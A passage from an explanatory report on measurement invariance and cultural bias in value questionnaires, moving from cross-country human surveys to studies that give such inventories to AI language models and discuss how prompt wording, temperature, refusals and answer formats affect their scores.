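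They also suggest counting disagreement between items as a source of uncertainty. One way is to treat the k items as a sample from all the items that researchers could have written. If dᵢ is the gap on item i and D is the average gap, the standard error is:

√[Σ(dᵢ − D)² / (k(k − 1))]

In the example, this is 0.30, as large as the average gap itself. Surveying more people would not reduce it.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke are right that the average gap is well defined, but it shows only that people in B rate these three items lower on average. To conclude that they value tradition less, a researcher needs a reason to think that answers to the odd item reflect how much people value tradition and not how the item is worded.

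### Trust in 39 European countries

Bratt takes a pragmatic position and tests how much the corrections matter. Bratt uses the answers that 546,954 people in 39 countries gave to the European Social Survey between 2002 and 2024. Three items measure trust in other people and three measure trust in political institutions. Scalar invariance failed across countries for both kinds of trust.

Bratt compared simple country averages with scores from alignment, which adjusts for non-invariant items. Across countries, the two correlated at 0.994 or more for social trust and 0.983 or more for political trust. Within a country over time, agreement was usually as close, but for political trust the correlation fell to 0.90 in the United Kingdom and 0.79 in Belgium. The simple averages' confidence intervals were also too narrow by comparison, so a researcher using them would conclude too readily that two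 countries differ.

The survey also had a known fault, because nine of the 31 countries in the tenth round replaced interviewers with self-completion questionnaires during the pandemic. Reported trust fell in those countries and recovered in the next round, while the others showed no such drop. The invariance test did not detect this problem. Among countries that took part in all three rounds, it flagged 18 per cent of the loadings and intercepts for political trust as non-invariant in the tenth round, compared with 27 per cent in the ninth and 23 per cent in the eleventh.

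An invariance test finds items that behave differently from the others. If answering without an interviewer lowers all three ratings by about the same amount, the test treats the change as a real fall in trust. This case contradicts Leitgöb and colleagues' claim that invariance "simply guarantees" that measures can be compared.

It also limits what Bratt's high correlations can show, because simple averages and aligned scores both contain the error from the missing interviewer, so they can agree closely and both be wrong. Trust is also an easy case, since its six items fitted the expected two constructs very well in every round, unlike the items for tradition and conformity. Bratt recommends simple averages only for describing countries, and wants researchers to keep running invariance tests alongside them.

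### Which comparisons survive

The two sides permit different comparisons when scalar invariance fails:

| Comparison | If comparisons require invariance | If outside links validate the index |
|---|---|---|
| How a value relates to age or voting within each country | Allowed if metric invariance holds | Allowed, but individual answers are noisy |
| How country averages correlate with an outside variable | Not allowed unless a looser test succeeds | Allowed |
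| Which of two countries ranks higher | Not allowed unless a looser test succeeds | Allowed if the countries are far apart |
| How large the gap between two countries is | Not allowed unless a looser test succeeds | Outside links cannot establish it |

Robitzsch and Lüdtke add a condition to the first row. Equal loadings are not enough if an item is related to age for reasons other than the construct. For example, older people might rate the item about religious customs higher because they grew up with those customs, regardless of how much they value tradition in general.

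The last row follows from how correlations work. Doubling every country's score, or adding a point to each, changes the gaps or the levels but leaves every correlation unchanged. Bratt warns that a correlation can also hide a large error in one country. If 20 countries are evenly spaced on a scale and an error moves one from the middle up by five places, the faulty scores still correlate at 0.98 with the true ones. An index can therefore predict democracy very well across the world even if its score for Ghana is badly wrong.

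### The standard for a fairness verdict

Kusano and colleagues trace invariance testing to a concern for fairness. Early intelligence tests were used to select people for schools, jobs and the army, and some researchers used differences in average scores to claim that some races were superior. Later psychologists wanted tests on which two applicants of equal ability would get equal scores, whatever group they belonged to. Kusano and colleagues accept strict invariance for this purpose but object to applying it to cultural research, where nobody is being selected and differences between groups are the subject of study.

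They overstate the conflict when they write that invariance techniques aim to remove all differences between groups, since an invariant scale can still show real ones. Their main point, that the standard should depend on the purpose, is sound, but it is a reason not to relax the standard for fairness verdicts. A researcher who correlates values with democracy can tolerate a wrong score for one country, because the other countries outweigh it. If someone uses the same scores to decide whether an AI model is fair to that country's people, the error falls entirely on them. The verdict also depends on how far the model is from each population, which correlations with outside variables cannot establish.

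Comparing individuals requires more than scalar invariance. Sočan's *Beyond Scalar Invariance* shows that two people from different groups with the same score are sure to have the same expected level of the construct only if the groups also have equal averages and equally reliable scores. Suppose the group averages are 3 and 5, the reliability is 0.6 in both, and one person from each group scores 4. Part of each person's distance from their group's average is probably random error, so the best estimates of their true levels are 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.6 and 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.4. With a reliability of 0.9, the estimates would be 3.9 and 4.1. Several of Schwartz's values have reliabilities close to 0.6, so a chatbot that inferred two users' values from equal scores could misjudge both, even with a perfectly invariant questionnaire.

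## What a Western-derived inventory can leave out

Invariance tests examine only how people answer the questions they are asked, so a questionnaire can pass every test and still omit the goals a population cares about most.

Suppose people in one country give ten values an average rating of 4.0 and rate benevolence highest, at 5.0. After centring, benevolence scores +1.0 and ranks first. If the survey had also included a local value that these people rate at 6.0, the average would be 4.18, and benevolence would rank second at +0.82. Researchers could not learn from the original ten scores that a higher-rated value was missing.

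### Imposed and local measures

Psychologists call a questionnaire imposed, or imposed-etic, when researchers take it from one culture and use it in another with little more than a translation. A local, or emic, measure starts from the concepts that people in the culture use themselves. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues, 2026) describes nine levels of adaptation between these extremes, including replacing some items with more relevant ones. Literal translation can change the meaning of even a simple word like "talkative", which can sound like a criticism in Portuguese, Samoan or German. Better wording can solve that problem, but it cannot add topics missing from the original questionnaire.

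Personality research shows what local work can add. Most Western tests measure five broad traits known as the Big Five. The Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory combines similar traits with a factor called interpersonal relatedness, which covers saving face for oneself and others, maintaining surface harmony and returning favours. For the South African Personality Inventory, researchers studied how speakers of the country's 11 official languages describe people. They kept four of the Big Five but replaced the fifth, agreeableness, with two broader factors about how people treat others. Sheppard and colleagues report that this structure was equivalent across four South African ethnic groups, so a measure with local content can also pass tests of comparability.

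### The Chinese Value Survey

The best-known local value survey, the Chinese Value Survey, dates from the mid-1980s. According to Knowledge Jump's *Long-Term vs Short-Term Orientation*, Michael Bond, a Canadian researcher working in the Far East, asked Chinese social scientists to list at least ten basic values of Chinese people. The resulting survey had 40 items, and university students in 22 countries answered it.

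A factor analysis of the countries' average scores produced four dimensions. Three correlated strongly with three of Hofstede's original four. The fourth, "Confucian work dynamism", which includes thrift and persistence, matched none of his. It correlated at 0.70 with economic growth from 1965 onwards, and Hofstede later added it to his scheme as long-term orientation.

With only 22 countries, the true correlation with growth could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to almost 0.9. The new dimension is still good evidence that Hofstede's questionnaire missed something. But a list that starts in China also reflects its authors' culture, and the Chinese survey had no dimension that matched Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance.

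The result is weaker evidence against Schwartz's inventories. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) argues that nearly all the items in the Chinese list and several others fit one of the ten basic values. However, a theory can have a category for a value without its questionnaire measuring that value well, as the example of filial piety shows.

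### Filial piety

The Chinese Value Survey's item on filial piety covers honouring ancestors as well as obeying, respecting and financially supporting one's parents. The closest item in the Schwartz Value Survey is "honouring parents and elders", which counts toward conformity. Schwartz found it among the conformity items in 93 per cent of 97 samples, so its meaning seems fairly stable across cultures. But the item does not mention ancestors or financial support, and the conformity score averages it with politeness, obedience and self-discipline. Someone who rates honouring parents 7, the top rating, and the other three items 4 scores 4.75, the same as someone who rates honouring parents 4 and the others 5.

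The PVQ-40 has an item about respecting one's parents, but the PVQ-21 and the 57-item PVQ-RR have no items about parents. Wang and colleagues name filial piety as a core Confucian value, yet their Chinese version of the PVQ-RR kept the content of all 57 items unchanged. Their respondents' answers therefore cannot show how much Chinese people value filial piety, nor can an AI model's answers to this questionnaire show how much weight the model gives it.

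### Cases from Africa and India

*The structure of values among Northern Sotho speaking people in South Africa* (Renner, Peltzer and Phaswana, 2003) compares a locally compiled classification of values with a German one. Religion and social commitment played a larger part in the Northern Sotho classification, and religious values correlated with social concerns. Schwartz's inventories score religious faith under tradition and most concern for others under benevolence or universalism. His theory can accommodate the correlation, since tradition and benevolence are close together on his circle of values, but a profile that scores them separately would not show that Northern Sotho speakers tend to connect them.

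Ubuntu raises a similar problem. The word comes from Xhosa and Zulu, and *Ubuntu in Namibia and Kenya* describes it as a moral ideal of humanity, compassion, generosity and respect that places the community above oneself. It is often expressed as "I am because we are". Schwartz's inventories have items on helping others and on justice. Supporters of ubuntu would presumably rate these highly, but so would many people who think of generosity as a free choice by an independent individual. The items do not measure whether respondents believe that someone becomes a full person only through others, which is the distinctive part of ubuntu.

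The Hindu Gratitude Scale, an Indian measure with 15 items, starts from *ṛṇas*, sacred obligations that each person has to fulfil in their lifetime. *The science of variation in gratitude* lists its five dimensions as appreciation for:

- fellow human beings
- family, ancestors and cultural values
- God
- knowledge, skills and talents
- the ecosystem

In Schwartz's terms, the ecosystem falls under universalism, and ancestors and God under tradition. Someone who protects nature to repay a debt and someone who just loves forests could therefore get the same universalism score.

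These cases show that people can have concepts with no separate score in Schwartz's inventory, but not that those concepts matter more to them than the values it lists. The gratitude scale, for instance, does not compare gratitude with anything else, and a theme can take up much of a classification without being the one people rate highest.

### How deleting items narrows a scale

Researchers often respond to a failed invariance test by deleting the items that work differently across countries. For example, Cieciuch and Davidov dropped six items when they compared Poles and Germans on the PVQ-40. In *Measurement Invariance*, Boehnke asks whether this practice makes knowledge from around the world more Western.

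Suppose researchers in country A write four items about care for one's parents and also use them in country B, with these average ratings:

| Item | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping in touch with them | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Showing them affection | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Obeying them as an adult | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Supporting them financially | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Average of all four | 3.75 | 5.0 |
| Average after deleting the last two | 5.0 | 5.0 |

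In B, people who rate one item highly tend to rate all four highly. In A, ratings of obedience and financial support are only weakly related to ratings of the other two, so these two items load differently in the two countries and the researchers delete them. The remaining scale is invariant, but it no longer shows how the countries differ. It contains only items that A's researchers wrote and that people in B also treat as part of caring for parents. The questionnaire never included anything that only someone from B would have thought to ask about, such as tending the family graves.

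Deleting an item can also be the right decision. If people in B support their parents mainly because the country has no state pension, the item on money measures something other than devotion. The statistics look the same whether or not the item measures devotion, so researchers need to know the country to decide whether to delete it.

The Schwartz Value Survey is a similar case. Schwartz and Bardi calculate its ten value scores from only 45 of its 56 values, the ones with nearly the same meaning across cultures. The 11 they leave out include a spiritual life, meaning in life, inner harmony and detachment. This makes comparisons between countries more reliable, but people who put these goals first can no longer show it in their scores.

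### Letting each culture write its own items

Some projects have researchers in several cultures write items independently, translate them into a common language and keep those that translate well. They usually still delete any that fail the invariance test. Boehnke proposes a more radical procedure:

1. Researchers from each culture agree that they can measure a certain construct.
2. Each team writes its own items.
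3. Each team collects answers in its own country, without translating the items.
4. A factor analysis in each country shows how strongly each item loads on the main factor, and the team ranks its items accordingly.
5. The researchers combine the data and test for invariance.

The items no longer have to mean the same thing, as long as they correlate with one another in the same way. In a 2023 Constructor University statement, Boehnke gives the example of a questionnaire on fathers' warmth. Fathers in Scandinavia and Zimbabwe show affection very differently, so a questionnaire written for one group could make the other look cold.

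The procedure gives each culture relevant items, but it makes average scores hard to compare. One team could raise its country's average by writing items that are easier to agree with. Selecting the items with the highest loadings in each country also makes the loadings similar from the start, so passing the test is weaker evidence that the items are comparable. A matching pattern of correlations doesn't show that the constructs match either. Three items on warmth in one country could correlate with each other at 0.5, and so could three items on strictness in another.

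The method is therefore better suited to testing whether warmer fathers have happier children in both places than to measuring where fathers are warmer. For population profiles, a safer compromise is a core of shared items with local additions. Researchers would compare countries on the core and report the local items separately.

### Schwartz's search for missing values

Schwartz took the risk of omission seriously from early on, although his theory began with an American list, the 36 values that Rokeach had drawn from sources including published work and interviews in Michigan. In *Toward a universal psychological structure of human values*, Schwartz and Bilsky used those 36 values to test an early version of the theory on 455 people in Israel and 331 in Germany. The later Schwartz Value Survey drew on a much wider pool, which Schwartz and Bardi say included earlier surveys from Africa,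 the Far East and the West, as well as texts from the world's major religions.

Schwartz also invited local collaborators to add missing values, and they did in 19 of the 97 samples in the 1994 study. He mapped each of these samples by multidimensional scaling to see where the additions fell. Among Polish teachers, four values about good citizenship formed a separate region between security and conformity. Among Polish students, they fell within security. All the other additions fell where one would expect. For example, chastity fell with tradition and cleverness with achievement.

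Schwartz also looked for gaps in the map. When he removed all the items for one of the four broad groups of values, an empty area regularly appeared, but the full list left no large gaps in any sample. He takes this as a sign that no major kind of motivation is missing, but acknowledges that it is not definitive proof.

Schwartz and Sagiv (1995), in *Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values*, looked for local meanings among the values already on the list. In the average sample, about nine of the 56 values (16 per cent) fell outside their expected region. By retesting people and splitting samples at random, they estimated that two thirds of departures from the expected pattern came from unreliable measurement and one third from culture. This suggests that about three values per sample had a distinctly local meaning.

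These checks are good evidence against the charge that the theory ignores whole areas of human motivation, but weaker evidence that the scores capture what each population cares about most.

Schwartz's collaborators started from a list of 56 values and added to it, while the Chinese scholars wrote their own list. People who read a long list first may find it harder to think of values that are missing from it. The respondents were also a narrow group, since 83 of the 97 samples consisted of teachers or university students.

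Chastity falls in the tradition region of the map because people who value tradition also tend to value chastity. But if the correlation between the two is 0.5, tradition scores account for only a quarter of the variation in how people rate chastity. A flat map has to place every value somewhere, even one that differs from the others in a way that needs a third dimension, so looking for gaps can reveal a missing part of the circle but not a missing dimension.

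Schwartz's treatment of spirituality shows that his search was designed to find values shared across cultures. The survey included items for spirituality, a possible eleventh value about finding meaning in life. These items formed a distinct region in only 42 per cent of the samples, even after Schwartz relaxed the criterion, so he left spirituality out of the theory. He argues that being able to reject a value makes the evidence for the other ten more credible. That is reasonable if the aim is to find values that people distinguish everywhere. But spirituality formed a distinct region in about 41 samples, and leaving it out may lose something important in those places. Schwartz's founding article, *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), describes its results as a foundation for later research on what is specific to each culture, and an inventory of shared values leaves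 that research still to be done.

### Face and humility

The refined theory of 2012 counts face and humility, both prominent in research on East Asia, as separate values among its nineteen. Schwartz and colleagues identified them mainly by re-examining existing survey data, including maps of 344 samples from 83 countries. Two items previously used to measure power, on social recognition and public image, lay closer to security than the other power items did, and became the basis for face. The researchers separated humility from tradition, whose definition had never mentioned it.

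Adding face corrected an omission, because no item in the earlier portrait questionnaires measured it. But the new questionnaire was first tested in ten countries, none of them in East Asia, South Asia or Africa.

The new value also covers only part of what Chinese researchers mean by face. Its definition mentions only one's own public image, while the Chinese personality inventory also includes protecting other people from embarrassment. Wang and colleagues found an alpha of only 0.54 for the three face items, so the items may not form a single construct in China.

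### Three meanings of "universal"

Researchers who call a set of values universal may mean that people everywhere recognise them, that people everywhere rank them alike, or that they ought to guide everyone. Schwartz's evidence is strongest for recognition. In 84 per cent of the 97 samples, each of the ten values either formed its own region or merged only with a neighbour. The opposition between openness to change and conservation appeared in 96 samples, and the one between self-enhancement and self-transcendence in 94. Recognising a value in this sense means distinguishing it from other goals, which people can do even with values they reject. The Schwartz Value Survey includes a rating of −1 for values the respondent opposes.

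Evidence that people in different countries recognise the same values cannot show that they rank those values similarly. The evidence comes from correlations within each country, which would stay the same even if everyone there rated conformity two points higher.

Schwartz and Bardi compared average scores to study how people rank values. In 13 representative or nearly representative samples, a country's profile correlated at 0.92 on average with that of the other countries. Benevolence usually came first and power last. But black African teachers and students put conformity first in every sample and gave self-direction unusually little importance. African students' profiles correlated at only 0.73 with the worldwide average but at 0.94 with one another, so they seem to largely share a different order of priorities. Respondents in some of these samples answered the survey's abstract questions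 unreliably, which may explain part of the difference.

Schwartz and Bardi also tested whether the ranking depends on the choice of items by randomly splitting the items into two halves 20 times. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.82 on average after a correction for length. The ranking therefore depends little on which of the existing items researchers use, but the test cannot show where a value that the inventory has no items for would rank.

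A country's average ratings can also differ from the priorities of its people, as *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (2020) argues. Suppose half a country rates stimulation 6, benevolence 5 and security 2, and the other half rates them 2, 5 and 6. The averages are 4, 5 and 4, so benevolence has the highest average even though nobody rates it highest. The article proposes grouping people by their pattern of ratings and comparing how common each pattern is in different countries.

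Neither recognition nor agreement shows that a value ought to guide everyone. Power formed its own region in 92 per cent of Schwartz's samples and benevolence in only 63 per cent, but few people would conclude that power is the better guide to life. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that benevolence ranks first because groups need cooperation to survive. This may explain why parents and teachers promote it, but a value can help one group survive at the expense of others. They also note that universalism, which extends concern to outsiders, may threaten a group's solidarity during a conflict, but this does not make universalism wrong.

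A value can also apply to everyone even if few people hold it. According to *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, African philosophers have developed ubuntu into a moral theory in which individuals must submit to their community to qualify for personhood. Whether people elsewhere should accept this theory depends on the arguments for it, and a survey showing that few of them do would not refute it.

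## What AI models score on value inventories

An inventory can score people and models only on the values it contains. Giving an inventory to a model also requires choices that don't arise when surveying people, such as who the model should pretend to be and how many times to repeat a question. In some studies, these choices change the model's scores by as much as scores differ between countries.

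### Giving the questionnaire to a model

Researchers often send each item as a separate prompt. Tao and colleagues did this with the ten questions behind the cultural map, rewriting the reply instructions until the models followed them. For most models, they also tried ten descriptions of the respondent, replacing "average human being" with phrases such as "typical person" and "world citizen", and averaged the resulting map positions.

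Other researchers send a whole questionnaire at once. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) includes several prompts for the PVQ-40, all asking for a numbered list of ratings. One tells the model to answer like an individual reflecting on their current inner state. Another asks how well each statement fits the values typically associated with the model's responses. Because the first asks the model to play a person and the second asks it to describe itself, the scores could differ without either being wrong.

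Researchers also have to decide how much randomness to allow in a model's answers. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, then picking one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely option. Suppose a model gives the answer "2" a probability of 60 per cent and "3" 40 per cent. At temperature 0 it always answers 2, while at temperature 1 it answers 3 in two runs out of five on average, which gives a mean score of 2.4.

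Tao and colleagues used temperature 0 and sent each version of a prompt once. Repeating a prompt at that setting adds little information. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) asked twenty models each of 224 questions at least 30 times, and the typical model gave the same answer in about 99.5 per cent of runs. That model's 6,720 or more answers therefore contain barely more information than 224 would.

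The items of well-known questionnaires are also on the internet. Ye and colleagues warn that a model may have been trained on them and may reproduce a memorised pattern.

### Five GPT models on the cultural map

The best-known evidence that models lean towards Western values comes from Tao and colleagues, whose study appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024. They tested five models that OpenAI released between May 2020 and May 2024, with all prompts in English, and measured the straight-line distance on the map from each model to 107 countries and territories. These are the results for four of them:

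| Model | Nearest country (distance) | Farthest country (distance) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24) | Jordan (5.14) |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86) | Jordan (4.19) |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21) | Jordan (4.34) |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20) | Jordan (4.10) |

The other countries closest to the models were also mostly English-speaking or Protestant European, and the farthest were mostly African or Islamic, such as Libya and Ghana. All five models leaned towards self-expression values. They varied more on the scale from traditional to secular values, with no trend over time. Tao and colleagues suggest that the lean towards self-expression could come from the English prompts, the training text or the values of a US-based development team, but their study cannot separate these causes.

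### Twelve models and thirty wordings

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test in May and July 2026 to find out how precise such positions are. They built their map from the 88 countries with complete data and tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine small models that anyone can download. Four of the nine came from Chinese developers, and another, AceGPT, was a Saudi–Chinese model for Arabic speakers.

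They asked every question in thirty wordings, combining Tao's ten descriptions of the respondent with three tones. The standard tone was neutral. The friendly one included phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the combative one told the model to answer "directly and decisively". They also sent one of the standard prompts ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's chance picks. For each model and question they then calculated:

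noise ratio = (sampling noise + wording noise) / spread between models

Sampling noise is the standard deviation of the ten repeated answers, and wording noise is the standard deviation across the thirty wordings. The spread between models is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The ratio is the sum of the two noises divided by this spread. If it is above 1, a single answer cannot reliably distinguish a model from the panel average. For example, when Google's Gemma2-2B rated the importance of God from 1 to 10, its sampling noise was 1.62, its wording noise was 1.52 and the spread between models was 1.90, so the ratio was (1.62 + 1.52) / 1.90 = 1.65.

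The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that had enough answers. The median was 0.87, and the highest was 5.56, for AceGPT on abortion. Overall, the abortion question was the least reliable and the question on qualities to encourage in children was the most reliable. The table shows the positions of nine of the models under the standard tone.

| Model | Self-expression | Secular-rational | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
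|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | none | none | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT-7B | none | none | 4 of 9 |

Claude's figure is a lower limit because Anthropic does not let users set a random seed, so the study recorded Claude's sampling noise as zero.

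Adding the two kinds of noise is a cautious choice. If they are independent, the usual method takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which lowers Gemma2-2B's ratio from 1.65 to 1.17. For Qwen2.5-7B on happiness, it lowers the ratio from 1.26 to 0.93, so the count of 49 depends partly on the formula. The ratio also describes single answers, while a position on the map averages answers to ten wordings, which cancels much of the random variation.

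Averaging over the ten wordings cannot cancel the effect of tone, because tone changes all of them at once. Switching from the standard tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 units on the map, more than the 1.69 units that separated it from GPT-4o under the standard tone. A stable score may still not be sensible. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11 units, but its score for secular values was so high that Nguyen and Ahmad could mark it only at the edge of their chart.

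Nguyen and Ahmad call the spread between models the "cultural signal", which can be misleading because the calculation uses no country's answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, for example, rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 ("always justifiable") under every wording. If all twelve models had done so, the signal would have been zero, even though their answers would have been far from those of a country where most people choose 1. A high ratio therefore means that we cannot tell a model apart from other models on that question, but the model may still be clearly closer to Sweden than to Jordan.

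### Refusals

Two of the twelve models have no position because a position requires answers to all ten questions. Meta's Llama3.1-8B declined to rate homosexuality and abortion under all thirty wordings, and AceGPT declined to rate national pride. Refusal depends partly on the settings. With a higher temperature and the first standard prompt, Llama answered the question on homosexuality in three of ten runs.

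Researchers have no good way to fill the gaps that refusals leave. If they record a refusal as zero variation, the model looks perfectly consistent. If they enter the middle of the scale, they give the model a moderate opinion that it never expressed. Nguyen and Ahmad entered the middle of the scale for AceGPT, an Arabic model, as an illustration, and the model came out closest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe. Dropping a question loses useful information, since questions on religion, sexuality and national pride account for much of the distance between countries on the map. The missing answers are also not random, because developers train models to be careful with these same subjects.

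Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the results noisier. AceGPT sometimes declined to say how important God was, so Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God". The median noise ratio for that question was 1.45, the highest of the ten questions. With the original survey wording, it fell to 0.95.

Refusals are much rarer when the questions describe a practical decision. In the English version of Didenko and colleagues' test, 1.8 per cent of the answers were unusable, most of them blank or unreadable. Replacing them with the model's most common answer barely affected the results.

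### Answer formats and roles

Even the order of the answer options can matter. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 survey questions. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between 15 countries' answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. One step on a four-point question is 0.33, so a model's answers shift by about 0.11 on average if a third of them move one step in the same direction.

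Khan and colleagues also asked the models to judge pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist and collectivist versions of the same letter. Asking the models to give reasons before rating significantly changed their preferences on three of Hofstede's six dimensions. So did telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, although a coach and a manager might reasonably judge a letter differently.

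Their clearest example is the effect of adding a neutral option. Earlier researchers had forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking of 11 countries with a four-point scale, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The six-point scale of Schwartz's portrait questionnaires also has no neutral option, so a model with no preference still has to choose one side of the scale.

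Schwartz profiles change with the format too. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave the PVQ-40 and 5,144 situations to 35 versions of open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each situation, the models rated possible responses separately, chose between pairs of them and wrote their own answer. The researchers inferred a ranking of the ten Schwartz values from each format. Across the 17 versions with complete data, the median correlation was 0.73 between the rankings from ratings and choices, but only 0.43 between those from ratings and written answers. Part of this gap may come from the software that inferred values from the written text. Didenko and colleagues report that, in the same study, the PVQ-40 results hardly correlated with the written answers (a median of 0.04 across 14 versions), which raises the question of whether the questionnaire measures a model's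 values.

Didenko and colleagues looked for something that such changes don't affect. Their 224 questions describe everyday dilemmas, each with two defensible options. One option is more emancipative than obedient, or more secular than religious, and a model's score is the share of questions on which it picks that option. The questions cover seven themes and put the model in one of four roles, where it advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses for a person or judges another person's behaviour. They tested twenty models, mostly from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several Russian systems.

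The scores depended heavily on the questions. On average, the models chose the emancipative or secular option 80 per cent of the time when judging someone else and 57 per cent when acting as an agent. Across themes, the share ranged from 55 per cent for science to 76 per cent for family. The models roughly kept their order, however. Their rankings in different roles correlated at 0.65 on average for emancipative values and 0.35 for secular ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first or second in every role on both axes, while T-Lite, a Russian model in the middle of the table, moved from nineteenth to fourth on emancipative values depending on its role.

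Part of this stable order may come from how the answer options were arranged. The more emancipative or secular option came second in 91.5 per cent of the questions where the researchers could identify it automatically, and they never reversed the options in the main test. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore score high in every role. A small pilot found no substantial effect of option order, but its details have not survived. No people have answered these questions, so the scores rank models against one another and cannot show which country a model resembles.

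### Naming a country or changing the language

A researcher can also tell a model to answer like someone from a particular country. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was born and living in a given country, its average distance from the country's real position fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and it moved closer for 71 per cent of countries. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland.

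Khan and colleagues got worse results with 15 countries. Models answering as a given nationality were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as countries were from one another. Prompts optimised by software reduced this to 1.94 times. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because a country's average is rarely at the end of a scale, while a single answer often is. Many real people would also be farther from their country's average than a neighbouring country is. The study also compared each answer separately, whereas the cultural map combines ten answers into two scores, in which errors can cancel out.

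Prompting in the local language is less direct, and it cannot distinguish countries that share a language, such as Portugal and Brazil. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) compared models' answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with World Values Survey data. They argue that a model can be skilled in a language without its answers reflecting the values of the people who speak it.

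The size of the language effect seems to depend on the questions. In an earlier study of six models and five languages, Didenko and colleagues asked short questions based on Hofstede's dimensions. Changing the language often made more difference than changing the model. With the newer dilemmas, they translated every question into Russian for eleven models. The average score moved by only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the English and Russian rankings correlated at 0.90 for emancipative values and 0.79 for secular ones. The Russian models did not shift more than the others. The researchers attribute the smaller effect to the more detailed scenarios, but the two studies also used different models and dimensions of culture.

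### How Western the models are

All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were on the self-expression side of the map, as Tao's five had been. The friendly and combative tones moved the models further in that direction on average, so the choice of tone does not explain the lean. The lean is well established for models answering in English, at least up to those that Nguyen and Ahmad tested in mid-2026. None of these studies covers the models released since then.

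A model's exact position is much less certain. In Tao's results, GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but a change of tone can move some models by two units, so that difference is far too small to interpret. The ten models in the later study fall on the same side of the map but are spread widely along the secular axis, from −1.72 to 3.96.

The cause of the lean is also unclear. The three Qwen models and Yi-6B were all on the self-expression side, though Chinese models would be expected to be closer to China if the lean came mainly from Western training text. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the short English questionnaire may contribute as much to the lean as the training text, but they did not test the models in Chinese or Arabic, so this remains a guess. Other methods do find differences by origin. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, compared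 outputs from ChatGPT and the Chinese ErnieBot and found distinct cultural perspectives.

The largest study, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), suggests that "Western" may be the wrong description of AI models' values. The researchers sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They converted World Values Survey questions into scores for Schwartz's ten values and compared the models with about 95,000 people surveyed between 2017 and 2022. They measured distance by combining the gap between two groups' averages with differences in how their answers vary. The two most dissimilar countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were farther than that from every country.

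About 92 per cent of the squared distance came from the averages. Of 21 representative models, 11 gave answers that varied less across repeated queries than people's answers do within any of the countries. Many of the commercial models were closest to a type of person who rates stimulation, power and self-direction highly, a type that makes up about a tenth of the people in the survey.

These results depend on how Zhang and colleagues assigned the survey questions to Schwartz's values. They are consistent with GPT-4o's closeness to Finland on the cultural map, because many different sets of ten answers produce the same two map scores, and a model can be placed near Finland without answering as Finns do. Even a model that resembles no country will have a nearest country on the map, and in these studies that has usually been a Western country.

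## Whether an inventory measures the same thing in a model as in a person

Comparing a model's score with a country's average requires scalar invariance, just as comparing two countries does. Under scalar invariance, a model and a group of Finns who value tradition equally would give the tradition items the same ratings on average. Without it, part of the difference between their scores reflects how the questionnaire works in a model, not a difference in values.

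Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should not assume an inventory measures the same thing in a model as in a person. They compare giving a model a personality test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot is dead. Test makers choose items and estimate loadings from the answers of a defined group, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. A language model does not belong to that group, so the items may relate to the construct differently, or the construct may not apply to it.

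*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) uses a stricter definition of validity, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the respondent and differences in it cause differences in the score. A model may agree that it worries about the future, but anxiety in people involves a lasting self and a body that can come to harm, and nobody has established that current models have either. Schwartz's values raise the same problem because he derived them partly from the needs of biological organisms. It is unclear, for example, what the PVQ-40's item about avoiding illness could measure in a model.

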